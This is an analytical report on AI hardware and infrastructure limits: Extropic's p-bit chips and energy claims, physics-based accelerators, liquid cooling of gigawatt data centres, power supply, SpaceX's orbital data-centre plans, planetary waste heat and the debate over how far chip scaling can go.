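Extropic, an American company, has built a small test chip called X0 and shipped dozens of development kits based on it. Its larger chip, Z1, has 269,568 p-bits, each connected to 16 neighbours. It updates them 50 million times a second, and Extropic expects it to draw less than one watt. According to Extropic's *From One to One Billion* (2026), the company has finished Z1's design and sent it for manufacture. Customers are due to get early access in 2027.

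The announcement also promises up to 10,000 times the energy efficiency of GPUs on suitable programs. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that Extropic and MIT researchers based a figure of this size on simulations. The figure applies to models designed for sampling, which few people currently use.

In September, Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) extended the efficiency claim to language models. It describes a family of transformer-like models for Z1 and estimates that one of them would use 139 times less energy per token than an NVIDIA H100. Extropic trained the models but did not run them on a Z1. It estimated the chip's energy use from experiments with similar p-bits on X0.

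Engineers had to change the transformer considerably to fit the chip. Each output of a Z1T layer depends on only four inputs, rather than on every input as in an ordinary transformer layer, because representing one input takes four p-bits and each p-bit has 16 connections. Z1T also uses 4-bit weights and replaces standard attention with a simpler way of gathering information from earlier tokens. An FPGA next to the Z1 handles everything that does not fit on the chip. Because of these changes, developers cannot load an existing language model such as Llama onto the chip and would have to train a new one with this design.

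The model in the energy estimate has 4 layers, each 512 numbers wide. A version with all its connections would have 11.55 million parameters, about 1/700 as many as Llama 3.1 8B. Extropic reports that the prediction error of its Z1T models falls steadily as they get larger and train longer, as it does for ordinary transformers. But these quality tests did not round the numbers passed between layers, which a real Z1 would have to do.

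### Where the factor of 139 comes from

The factor assumes that the H100 reaches 10 per cent of its peak arithmetic rate. At 50 per cent the advantage drops to 28-fold, and at 100 per cent to 14-fold. Extropic cites about 40 per cent for Llama 3, which would give an advantage of about 35-fold, but argues that very sparse models usually reach much lower rates on GPUs.

On the other hand, the energy per operation assumed for the H100 favours the GPU. Extropic labels its figure of 0.177 picojoules as 32-bit, but at 700 watts that works out to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is the chip's 8-bit rate if skipped multiplications by zero are counted as operations.

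A larger problem is that the H100 in the comparison runs the dense version of the model and skips no computation. The Z1 uses 13 femtojoules per sample and 32 samples per output, so its 8.74 nanojoules per token are enough for about 21,000 outputs. Each output has at most four weights, so the Z1 does at most about 84,000 multiplications per token, compared with 11.55 million on the GPU.

For the layers that run on the Z1, a fully used H100 would use an estimated 468 times as much energy. The Z1's smaller number of multiplications accounts for a factor of about 137, and its lower energy per operation for a factor of only 3.4. The Z1 would use about 52 femtojoules per operation, not much less than NVIDIA's figure of 66 for Rubin with 4-bit numbers.

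A GPU's owner can avoid multiplying by all those zeros by running a smaller dense model. Extropic found some evidence that dense models make better use of each operation than sparse ones. A fair comparison would therefore use the smallest dense model of equal quality, and would probably reduce the advantage a good deal.

The estimate also excludes the energy of moving data between the Z1 and the FPGA, and it does not determine how many Z1 chips the model needs. Most importantly, it leaves out the last step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary to choose the next one.

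| What the estimate counts | Energy per token |
|---|---|
| Z1 sampling | 0.009 µJ |
| Z1 and FPGA, without the last step | 0.29 µJ |
| Z1 and FPGA, with the last step | 136 µJ |
| H100 at 10% of peak, without the last step | 41 µJ |

Extropic leaves out the last step for both machines, so the omission is not designed to favour either. But in a model this small, that step would use most of the energy. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a common size, the H100 would use about 91 microjoules on it at 10 per cent of its peak rate, bringing its total to about 132 microjoules. The two complete systems would then use almost the same energy. A larger model would spend a smaller share of its energy on the last step. Extropic suggests handing that step to a GPU or another accelerator.

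Even without the last step, the FPGA uses 97 per cent of the system's energy, so improving the p-bits further would save almost no energy. Extropic hopes that a later chip could take over more of the FPGA's work and reach a 1,000-fold advantage.

The case for Z1T may be better on speed. Extropic estimates 17,000 tokens per second for a single user, compared with a measured 9,764 on an H100, again without the last step. The H100 ran at only 0.006 per cent of its peak rate in that test, and Extropic acknowledges that the H100 would be much more efficient if it processed many users' tokens together.

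### Physics-based chips and Normal Computing

Aifer, Belateche and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs*, place p-bits in a wider class of hardware. Several of them work at Normal Computing, a New York company that makes such chips. They point out that ordinary digital design uses energy to enforce four idealisations: logic gates have no memory of earlier inputs, signals travel in one direction, equal inputs always give equal outputs, and a common clock keeps everything in step. A physics-based chip drops at least one of these and uses the natural behaviour of its circuits for part of the calculation.

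A simple example is a circuit that inverts a matrix. Thermal noise makes the circuit's voltages fluctuate, and coupling two voltages correlates their fluctuations. If the circuit's components represent a matrix A, the averages of the products of these voltages are proportional to the entries of A's inverse. For the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the inverse has ⅔ on the diagonal and −⅓ elsewhere, so in suitable units each voltage has an average square of ⅔ and the two have an average product of −⅓. An ordinary computer needs a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the matrix's width, whereas the circuit's voltages all settle at once. The user still has to load the matrix and average the products for long enough to get the required precision.

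Normal Computing announced the tape-out of its first chip, CN101, in 2025. The chip is designed for linear algebra and random sampling, and the company says it could be up to 1,000 times more energy-efficient on selected AI and scientific tasks. Tape-out comes before anyone can test the finished chip, so this figure was a design goal rather than a measurement.

Researchers have measured the performance of other physics-based hardware, though mostly on small problems. Aifer and colleagues cite a machine that found low-energy states of 1,440 interacting bits over 1,000 times as fast as CPU software. On larger problems, such prototypes often lose their advantage because loading the data and reading out the answers take too long. Aifer and colleagues also cite a chip of coupled oscillators that solved optimisation problems using 10 to 100 times less energy than CPUs. Both comparisons are with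 CPUs, so they are little guide to how the machines would compare with a GPU or a dedicated digital circuit.

Many of these chips also have fixed connections, so software has to rearrange each problem to fit them. This takes considerable computation and can fail for large or densely connected problems. Aifer and colleagues propose chips with more adjustable connections and expect physics-based chips to work alongside CPUs and GPUs. As with any specialised circuit, the part of the program that still runs on other chips limits the total saving.

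Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, are among the best candidates because they already need random numbers at many steps. Simulations of molecules and materials are also a good fit. Transformers mostly multiply matrices, so a chip that inverts matrices or draws samples could do little of their computation. Aifer and colleagues therefore want researchers to design algorithms and circuits together, and to shift as much of a model's computation as possible into operations that the chip's physics can carry out efficiently. They compare this to the hardware lottery, in which transformers came to suit GPUs without anyone planning it.

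## A gigawatt data centre, on the ground and in orbit

Chips that recycle their energy or compute with noise are still at an early stage, so a one-gigawatt data centre still has to remove a gigawatt of heat. Such a site can power 230,000 to 400,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs. The higher figure comes from scaling up NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site. The lower one comes from the server maker Supermicro, whose *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows five megawatts for every 1,152 GPUs.

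### From the chip to the outdoor air

Heat flows from hot to cold, so the chip must be hotter than its coolant, and the coolant must be hotter than the air outside. Modern GPUs slow down at around 83 to 85 °C, according to the research organisation Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). If the air outside is at 35 °C, the temperature can drop by at most about 50 °C between the chip and the air.

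The heat first passes into a cold plate, a metal block on the chip with liquid running through it. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* says Rubin's coolant can enter at 45 °C and leaves at about 55 °C. At its warmest, the coolant is therefore roughly 30 °C below the temperature at which the chip slows down. At 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, the thermal resistance between the transistors and the coolant can be at most 30/2,300, or 0.013 °C per watt.

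The coolant removes heat at a rate equal to its flow rate times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. It is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol, and each litre absorbs about 4 kilojoules per degree. With a rise of 10 °C, one GPU needs about 3.5 litres per minute. Supermicro sizes the cooling for a rack, or cabinet, of 72 GPUs at 227 kilowatts, which requires about 340 litres per minute. A gigawatt site needs 25 cubic metres per second.

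Pipes carry the warm coolant to dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators with fans. The area of the radiators and the flow of air limit how much heat the coolers can remove. If the air enters at 35 °C and leaves at 45 °C, the fans of a gigawatt site must move more than 80,000 cubic metres of air per second.

### Why air gave way to liquid

Until recently, fans cooled servers by blowing air through them. A litre of coolant absorbs over 3,000 times as much heat per degree as a litre of air, so removing the same heat with air takes a much larger flow. NVIDIA says that data centres once operated at 20 kilowatts per rack. *Why NVIDIA Vera Rubin Needs Liquid-Cooled AI Data Centers* (Meghali, 2026) gives 40 kilowatts for Hopper systems and up to 130 for Blackwell. The table shows the flow each rack would need if the air or coolant warmed by 10 °C. It assumes that air enters through a front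 of 1.2 square metres.

| Rack | Heat | Air per second | Air speed | Coolant per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older servers | 20 kW | 1.7 m³ | 1.4 m/s | 0.5 litres |
| Hopper | 40 kW | 3.3 m³ | 2.8 m/s | 1.0 litres |
| Blackwell | 130 kW | 11 m³ | 9 m/s | 3.3 litres |
| Rubin | 227 kW | 19 m³ | 16 m/s | 5.7 litres |

Cooling a Rubin rack with air would require air to flow through its front at near-gale speed. Fan power rises roughly as the cube of air speed, because faster air meets more resistance and there is more of it to push. An elevenfold increase in speed would take over 1,000 times the power. Letting the air warm by 20 °C would halve the flow needed, but the smaller temperature difference between the chips and the air would make it harder for the chips to shed heat.

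GPUs that work on the same model exchange data constantly and benefit from short cables, which is a reason not to spread them over more racks. Liquid cooling lets them sit closer together. NVIDIA says a system that used to occupy six rack slots now fits in two. Earlier liquid-cooled servers still had fans for their smaller components, but Rubin has none.

### Why warm coolant saves energy

Many operators used to keep their data centres cold. If coolant has to enter the servers at 20 °C when the air outside is at 35 °C, a chiller must pump the heat uphill, as a refrigerator does. By the second law of thermodynamics, moving heat Q from a temperature T₁ to a higher one T₂ takes work of at least

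W = Q × (T₂ − T₁)/T₁

with temperatures in kelvin. Taking heat in at 20 °C and releasing it at 45 °C, warm enough to flow into the outdoor air, needs at least 25/293, or 8.5 per cent, of the heat. For a gigawatt site that is 85 megawatts, and real chillers use several times the minimum.

Coolant that can enter at 45 °C needs no chiller on such a day, because dry coolers alone can bring it down to that temperature. NVIDIA expects its design to need chillers for perhaps 1 per cent of the year in some climates. It cites industry estimates that, at sites using chillers, each degree of increase in coolant temperature cuts the cost of cooling energy by about 4 per cent. Cooling has historically taken up to 40 per cent of a data centre's electricity, but Forethought puts the share at 7 to 10 per cent for Google and Meta, which are among the most efficient operators.

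Dry coolers also save water. Conventional cooling towers get rid of heat by evaporation, and NVIDIA puts their consumption at 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or nearly 10 billion litres a year for a gigawatt site. The number is plausible, since evaporating that much water would remove about three-quarters of the site's heat.

TechRadar points out that IBM used warm-water cooling 16 years before Rubin, in a prototype supercomputer at ETH Zurich with 60 °C coolant. The drawback is that warmer coolant leaves the chip closer to its temperature limit, so it needs a better cold plate to stay below it.

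### Why stacked chips run hotter

Stacking chips shortens the wires between memory and arithmetic, which saves energy on data movement. But it also puts more heat under the same area of cold plate, and heat from the lower layers has to pass through all the layers above. Suppose that n layers each give off power P, and that each layer adds a thermal resistance r on the way up. The top resistance carries the heat of all n layers, the next carries that of n − 1, and so on down. The bottom layer is then hotter than the cold plate by

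P × r × n(n + 1)/2

Ten layers therefore give a temperature rise 55 times that of one.

The research institute imec simulated a GPU with four stacks of memory, each twelve chips high, on top of it instead of beside it, and with the cooling above the stacks. According to Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025), the GPU's peak temperature was 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C for the side-by-side arrangement.

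Imec brought the stacked version down to 70.8 °C by merging memory stacks, improving the silicon's heat conduction, cooling both sides and slowing the GPU. Halving the clock rate alone lowered the peak from 120 °C to below 100 °C and made training steps 28 per cent slower. Imec still found that the stacked package did more work per unit area than the side-by-side one, so heat reduces the gain in speed from stacking but does not rule it out.

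### Power for the largest sites

A site that runs at one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours of electricity. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world's data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, about as much as 114 such sites. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that this is a doubling, and that AI facilities account for about three-quarters of the increase. The projected total is about 3 per cent of the 33,600 terawatt-hours that Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* gives for world electricity consumption in 2030.

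Doubling in five years means growing by 15 per cent a year. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts growth in 2025 at 17 per cent for all data centres and 50 per cent for those focused on AI. Under the projection, total growth therefore slows slightly, even though the faster-growing AI data centres are becoming a larger share of the total.

The agency also tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that their total capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and should reach about 50 when all are complete. The sites would then average about 540 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site is large even among these.

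Data centres consume less power than their capacity would allow because they have spare equipment and unfilled space, and their servers are not always busy. Tom's Hardware puts the capacity of all existing data centres at 120 gigawatts and expects another 120 by the end of the decade. Consumption of 1,000 terawatt-hours a year would average 114 gigawatts, or 48 per cent of the combined capacity.

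Grid connections are a major cause of delay. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can support at peak demand, and the IEA expects that some will never be built. New transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as a large data centre. WAM's *IEA* (2026) reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts are stalled in connection queues worldwide, though these include power plants and batteries as well as data centres. Better use of existing lines and more flexible connections could let grids connect up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term.

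Some developers build their own power plants, as Elon Musk's company did for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, but gas turbines are in short supply, and Enlit reports that many of these projects are still at an early stage. AI also causes swings in power demand, because thousands of GPUs calculate in step and then pause together to exchange data. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that these swings can strain on-site gas plants, which makes batteries important. Even a site with enough power needs chips, and the IEA expects shortages of memory and advanced chip packaging to last for years.

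### Radiating a gigawatt in orbit

A solar panel in a suitable orbit is in sunlight almost all the time. Forethought estimates that it produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. An orbital data centre also needs no grid connection. But it has no air or water to carry heat away, so it can lose heat only by radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at temperature T emits at most σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and T is in kelvin.

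| Radiator temperature | Watts per m², each side | Two-sided panel for one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| −40 °C | 168 | 3.0 km² |
| 20 °C | 419 | 1.2 km² |
| 27 °C (300 K) | 459 | 1.1 km² |
| 40 °C | 545 | 0.92 km² |
| 55 °C | 657 | 0.76 km² |

These areas are for perfect emitters that absorb nothing. Sunlight near the Earth delivers 1,361 watts per square metre. A white panel that faced the Sun and absorbed a fifth of this light would take in 272 watts per square metre, which would raise the area needed at 300 kelvin from 1.1 to 1.5 square kilometres. Turning the panel edge-on to the Sun avoids most of this heating, although the Earth still warms the panel a little.

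The solar panels need more area than the radiators. At 25 per cent efficiency, the panels produce about 340 watts per square metre, so a gigawatt takes 2.9 square kilometres.

The International Space Station rejects 70 kilowatts from 422 square metres of radiator, or 166 watts per square metre, according to SpaceWar. At that rate, a gigawatt would need about 6 square kilometres. Critics often use the station to argue that real radiators are much worse, but the comparison understates what a data centre's radiators could emit, because the station's run cold. According to Forethought, their ammonia leaves at about −40 °C, and radiators at 20 to 40 °C would emit 2.5 to 3.3 times as much heat. At those temperatures, the station's technology would need about 1.8 to 2.4 square kilometres for a gigawatt.

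Weight is a bigger problem than area. Forethought puts the station's radiators at about 13 watts per kilogram, so a gigawatt would need 77,000 tonnes of them. It estimates that carbon-fibre panels could reach 175 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to 5,700 tonnes, but nobody has flown such panels at this scale. The US government's auditor, the GAO, describes cooling for large orbital data centres as unproven. It adds that the solar arrays would have to be larger than any launched and assembled in space as of April 2026.

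### SpaceX's Starmind and its rivals

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch Starmind, a constellation of up to a million data-centre satellites. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each satellite has 110 square metres of double-sided radiator, edge-on to the Sun, and solar panels that generate up to 250 kilowatts. Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) gives 120 gigawatts for the whole constellation, or 120 kilowatts per satellite.

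The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives a quick check on the design. If both faces of the 110 square metres radiate, they must emit 545 watts per square metre to shed 120 kilowatts, which requires a temperature of 40 °C. That is practical for a liquid-cooled GPU. Shedding 250 kilowatts would require 103 °C, which is hotter than the chips can run. The design therefore makes sense if 250 kilowatts is a brief peak or partly serves other purposes, but not if it is a continuous computing load.

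SpaceX has rivals, though their hardware is still experimental. Mediasat's *SpaceX Gets Approval to Launch 1 Million Data Center Satellites* (2026) lists Blue Origin, Google, Starcloud and Cowboy Space, which wants to launch 20,000 satellites. Starcloud's first satellite weighed 60 kilograms and carried a single H100. A Chinese constellation of 12 satellites has run a language model in orbit. SpaceX aims to launch its first Starmind satellite in the third quarter of 2027.

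Launch capacity looks like a tighter limit than cooling. US regulators currently allow 145 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, and Forethought estimates that these could carry about half a gigawatt a year in total. At that rate, launching 120 gigawatts would take about 240 years. Amazon, a competitor of SpaceX, objected that the plan could take centuries, according to Head Topics' *FCC Authorizes SpaceX to Deploy Up to 1 Million Starmind Data Center* (2026). If each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at about 2.5 gigawatts, because every later launch would only replace old satellites.

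SpaceX also needs Starship for its internet service. Mediasat calculates that launching the planned 100,000 Starlink satellites would take about 1,700 flights. Each satellite lasts five years, so maintaining that number would take 340 launches a year, more than twice the present allowance.

Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, concludes that launch capacity, cooling and chip life point to a pilot fleet at most. Canales used to work at Viasat, one of the companies that petitioned the FCC in the licensing case, but the launch numbers support his conclusion unless regulators allow far more flights. SpaceX says its goal needs thousands of launches a year. The licence requires one working satellite by November 2033 and 100,000 by November 2035. Meeting the second deadline would mean putting 12 gigawatts in orbit, which Forethought estimates would take about 3,500 launches.

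Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit either. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, based on a Meta cluster on the ground, so 38 per cent would have failed after five years. To make up for this, it adds 38 per cent to the cost of everything except the chips. That may be too much, because the average loss over the five years is 20 per cent, and 25 per cent more hardware at the start would deliver the same total computing.

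Forethought compares the five-year cost of a gigawatt, including $25.6 billion for the chips and servers in every case.

| Site | Launch price per kilogram | Five-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, grid power | none | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, own solar and gas power | none | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, conservative | $250 | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, middle case | $100 | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, optimistic | $50 | $30.3 billion |

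Launches now cost about $1,500 per kilogram, so the price has to fall 15-fold before orbital data centres can compete. Forethought expects that drop only if SpaceX can fly each Starship about ten times. According to IBM, a calculator by the engineer Andrew McCalip puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre at $51 billion in orbit, at current launch prices, and $16 billion on the ground. McCalip's totals probably leave out most of the chips, since $16 billion is less than Forethought's figure for the chips and servers alone.

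Orbital computing would be poorly suited to training large models even if it were cheap. Current links between distant satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second, far less than GPUs need to train a model together. Google proposes to fly satellites within about a kilometre of each other to reach 1,000 to 2,000 gigabits per second. Inference is easier because a satellite can answer a request without exchanging data with the others.

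### Waste heat and the planet

The Earth can also lose heat only by radiation. In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the planet's capacity to shed heat will become AI's main bottleneck within decades. They are right that fossil and nuclear fuels add heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. Solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that was already reaching the Earth.

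*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates that the Earth will reach 1.5 °C of warming in 6.5 years at the current rate of heating. The paper takes the Earth to be 0.3 °C below that limit and multiplies this by a heat capacity of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, which gives a remaining allowance of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. It then divides the allowance by the 2.19 × 10²² joules a year that the Earth currently absorbs beyond what it radiates.

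The 6.5-year calculation does not include heat from AI. The Earth is gaining heat mainly because greenhouse gases hold back its radiation, so the result would be the same if no data centre existed. The method also implies warming of 0.46 °C per decade, well above the 0.2 to 0.3 °C of recent decades. The difference is partly due to some of the heat sinking into the deep ocean. The risks of climate change increase with temperature, but 1.5 °C is a political target, and there is no evidence that the global ecosystem collapses once warming passes it.

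Data centres give off very little heat by comparison. The 1,000 terawatt-hours projected for 2030 are 3.6 × 10¹⁸ joules, about one six-thousandth of the Earth's yearly heat gain. Zhu and Zhu suggest that runaway AI growth could shorten the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to give off an average of 206 terawatts to use up the allowance in five years, which is 64 times the world's electricity consumption in 2025. A data centre that burns gas warms the planet far more through its carbon dioxide, which traps heat for centuries, than through the heat it gives off directly.

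Heat release does become a real limit at much higher power. For each degree of warming, the Earth radiates roughly 1.2 watts more per square metre, so a steady release of heat raises the temperature only until the extra radiation balances it. Over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, 0.3 °C of warming corresponds to about 180 terawatts of new heat. How soon data centres could reach that level depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rate.

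| Growth after 2030 | Years to reach 180 terawatts |
|---|---|
| 15% a year, as in the IEA's projection | 53 |
| 50% a year, as at AI-focused sites in 2025 | 18 |
| Tenfold every two years, as at the 93 large sites | 6 |

At the fastest of these rates, data centres would take only three more years to use as much electricity as the whole world is expected to use in 2030. Shortages of power plants, transmission lines and chips would stop such growth long before the planet's heat balance did.

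Zhu and Zhu also contradict themselves about orbital data centres. In the first paper they recommend moving data centres off the planet, provided each one saves the Earth more heat than its launch releases. In the second they dismiss the idea, partly because launches take so much energy. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules. At 290 launches per gigawatt, that comes to 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, as much heat as a gigawatt data centre gives off in five and a half months. Satellites that last five years would therefore save the Earth about eleven times as much heat as their launches release, which meets the first paper's condition.

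## The dispute over how much further hardware can carry AI

Waste heat will not limit AI on a planetary scale for decades, but some researchers expect the chips themselves to limit it much sooner. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University predicted in his essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* that hardware scaling would last one or two more years. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do everything people can. Dettmers includes physical work in that definition and bases his conclusion partly on the cost of training robots, so his hardware argument could be wrong even if AGI never happens, or right even if it does.

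### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers argues that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help memory much less, because the data still has to travel. For example, a processor's small and large caches use the same technology, but the large ones are slower because they are further from the circuits that do the arithmetic. He thinks a manufacturer could easily build a chip that does 10¹⁹ operations per second, nearly 300 times as many as NVIDIA's Rubin at 4 bits, but that no memory could supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

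He also writes that the difficulty of moving data grows with the square of the distance. That is true of the delay along a bare wire, but with repeaters the delay grows only in proportion to length. The energy grows in proportion to length in both cases. The premise still holds, since a read from main memory takes over 10,000 times the energy of an addition.

Dettmers argues that GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. In his view, all gains since then have come from features that a designer can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, matrix circuits, stacked memory, circuits that move whole blocks of data, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. He is known for methods of running models at low precision, and he believes his own research has already identified the best short number formats, so that any further change would either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use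 more memory. The remaining gains would come from better connections within racks and data centres, and he expects those to end in 2026 or 2027.

Dettmers bases this deadline on the claim that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, he argues, AI developers got steady progress for steadily rising costs. Without those improvements, costs grow exponentially, and scaling becomes physically infeasible after "maybe one, maybe two more years". If software then improves AI more than scale does, the data centres become a liability.

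### Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs, answered within days. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his reply. Large training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak arithmetic capacity, and inference often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu thinks better software and training at 4 bits could together gain another order of magnitude. He adds that the models then in use had been trained on old hardware, and that the results of training on clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs were not yet known.

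Developers can probably recover some of the unused capacity in training. Some runs already use about 40 per cent of capacity, twice Fu's figure. Going from 8 to 4 bits doubles Rubin's rate again, and in NVIDIA's tests a model trained mostly at 4 bits and finished at 16 matched one trained at 16 bits throughout. Together these two gains make a factor of four, which equals about ten months of growth, since developers have been increasing training compute fivefold a year. Both are one-off gains of the kind Dettmers describes.

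Low utilisation during inference is weaker evidence of headroom. It mostly reflects the memory bottleneck that Dettmers gives as his first premise, and better kernels can't make memory faster.

Fu was right about old hardware. That same month, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Each run takes roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could have repeated the largest training run known at the time in about a month.

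When the two men debated in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI's effect depends on how widely and how well people use it. Both already relied on coding agents.

### Forethought's estimate at matched precision

Nine months before the exchange, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) roughly estimated that chip technology could improve by 2 orders of magnitude within CMOS and by 6 before reaching the Landauer limit. The CMOS estimate is the 200-fold gap that Ho and colleagues found between the H100 and their CMOS ceiling.

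Forethought derived its figure of 6 orders of magnitude by converting the Landauer limit into FLOP per joule. At the limit, one joule can erase about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. An 8-bit FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it discards at least 8 bits. Allowing 10 bit erasures per FLOP, to cover intermediate steps, gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Forethought put current chips at 10¹³ FLOP per joule, which leaves a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude.

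These figures mix three precisions. The 200-fold gap is for 16-bit numbers, the Landauer figure is for 8-bit numbers, and 10¹³ FLOP per joule is about what NVIDIA's Blackwell chips reach at 4 bits. The next table gives recalculated gaps for Rubin in orders of magnitude, with one precision per row. It uses Forethought's allowance of 1.25 erasures per bit of precision.

| Precision | Rubin (FLOP per joule) | CMOS ceiling | Gap | Landauer limit | Gap |
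|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 |
| 8-bit | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 |
| 16-bit | 1.7 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 |

So the mixing had little effect, and Forethought's totals were if anything slightly low. The number of erasures matters far more than the mixing. Ten per FLOP would require the chip to clear almost all its intermediate results without erasing them. A conventional 4-bit circuit makes around 300 switches per FLOP, and if each erased one bit at the Landauer limit, the ceiling would be 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule, 4.9 orders of magnitude above Rubin. If each switch also dissipated the 63 *kT* that reliable operation requires, the ceiling would be 1.3 × 10¹⁶, or 2.9 orders above Rubin, before counting any wires. Chips that dissipate their signal energy can therefore improve by only 2 to 3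 orders, and most of Forethought's 6 orders are open only to machines that recover that energy.

Even 2 orders of magnitude is much more than Dettmers allows. The two claims are only loosely comparable, though, because Forethought asked what physics permits, while Dettmers asked what engineers will manage in the next few years.

### What the new chips show

Rubin is the best test so far, because NVIDIA improved on Blackwell Ultra without moving to shorter number formats. Rubin does 2.3 times as many 4-bit operations per second, with a factor of 1.6 from higher power and 1.4 from better efficiency. Data movement improved faster. Per joule, Rubin reads 1.7 times as many bytes from memory as AMD's MI355X, from mid-2025, and OpenAI's Jalapeño reads nearly four times as many as the MI355X. Dettmers had made an exception for better stacked memory and packaging, but if data movement is the main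 constraint, that exception includes most of the hardware improvements that matter.

Rack-level performance was also still improving in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so their ratio, about 1.8, is a fair measure of the gain from better memory and faster links between chips.

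Over a longer period Dettmers looks better. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, did 312 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second on 400 watts. Rubin's 4-bit rate is 112 times as high, which breaks down as follows:

| Source of the gain, A100 to Rubin | Factor |
|---|---|
| More power per chip | 5.8 |
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | 8.8 |
| More 16-bit operations per joule | 2.2 |

A 2.2-fold improvement in six years is only 14 per cent a year. Most of the apparent progress in chips over this period came from using more electricity and fewer bits per number, and hardly any bits are left to remove.

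The evidence is against his actual claim, which is about performance per cost. Epoch AI (2026) finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Relative to 1 for the H100, it gives 1.8 for NVIDIA's GB200 and 2.3 for the GB300 in the last quarter of 2025, 4.4 for Amazon's Trainium2 and 5.9 for Google's TPU v6e. Some of this gain does not come from better hardware. The GB300's main advantage over the GB200 is faster 4-bit arithmetic, so shorter numbers probably account for part of its lead. Amazon and Google design their own chips and avoid NVIDIA's profit margin, which lowers the price without improving the hardware. Even so, a buyer still gets more computing per dollar than in 2018.

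### Money, power and software

Dettmers's account of costs is wrong about the past, when costs were already growing exponentially. In *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Heffernan relays Epoch AI's breakdown of how training runs have grown since 2018. Each year, developers used 1.7 times as many chips as the year before, ran them 1.5 times as long, and used chips that were 1.4 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth.

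If training compute grows fivefold a year and a dollar buys 49 per cent more compute each year, spending has to grow 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing at close to that rate, 3-fold a year at OpenAI and 4-fold at Anthropic.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's electrical power and its computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, at the end of each year. Comparing the two makes it possible to separate growth in computing due to better chips from growth due to more electricity.

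| End of year | Power | H100-equivalents | Per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

OpenAI's computing capacity rose 17-fold in two years. Power rose 9.5-fold, and computing per watt rose 1.8-fold, or about 1.34-fold a year, the same rate Heffernan quotes for the energy efficiency of AI supercomputers. On a logarithmic scale, better chips therefore accounted for about a fifth of the growth and more electricity for the rest.

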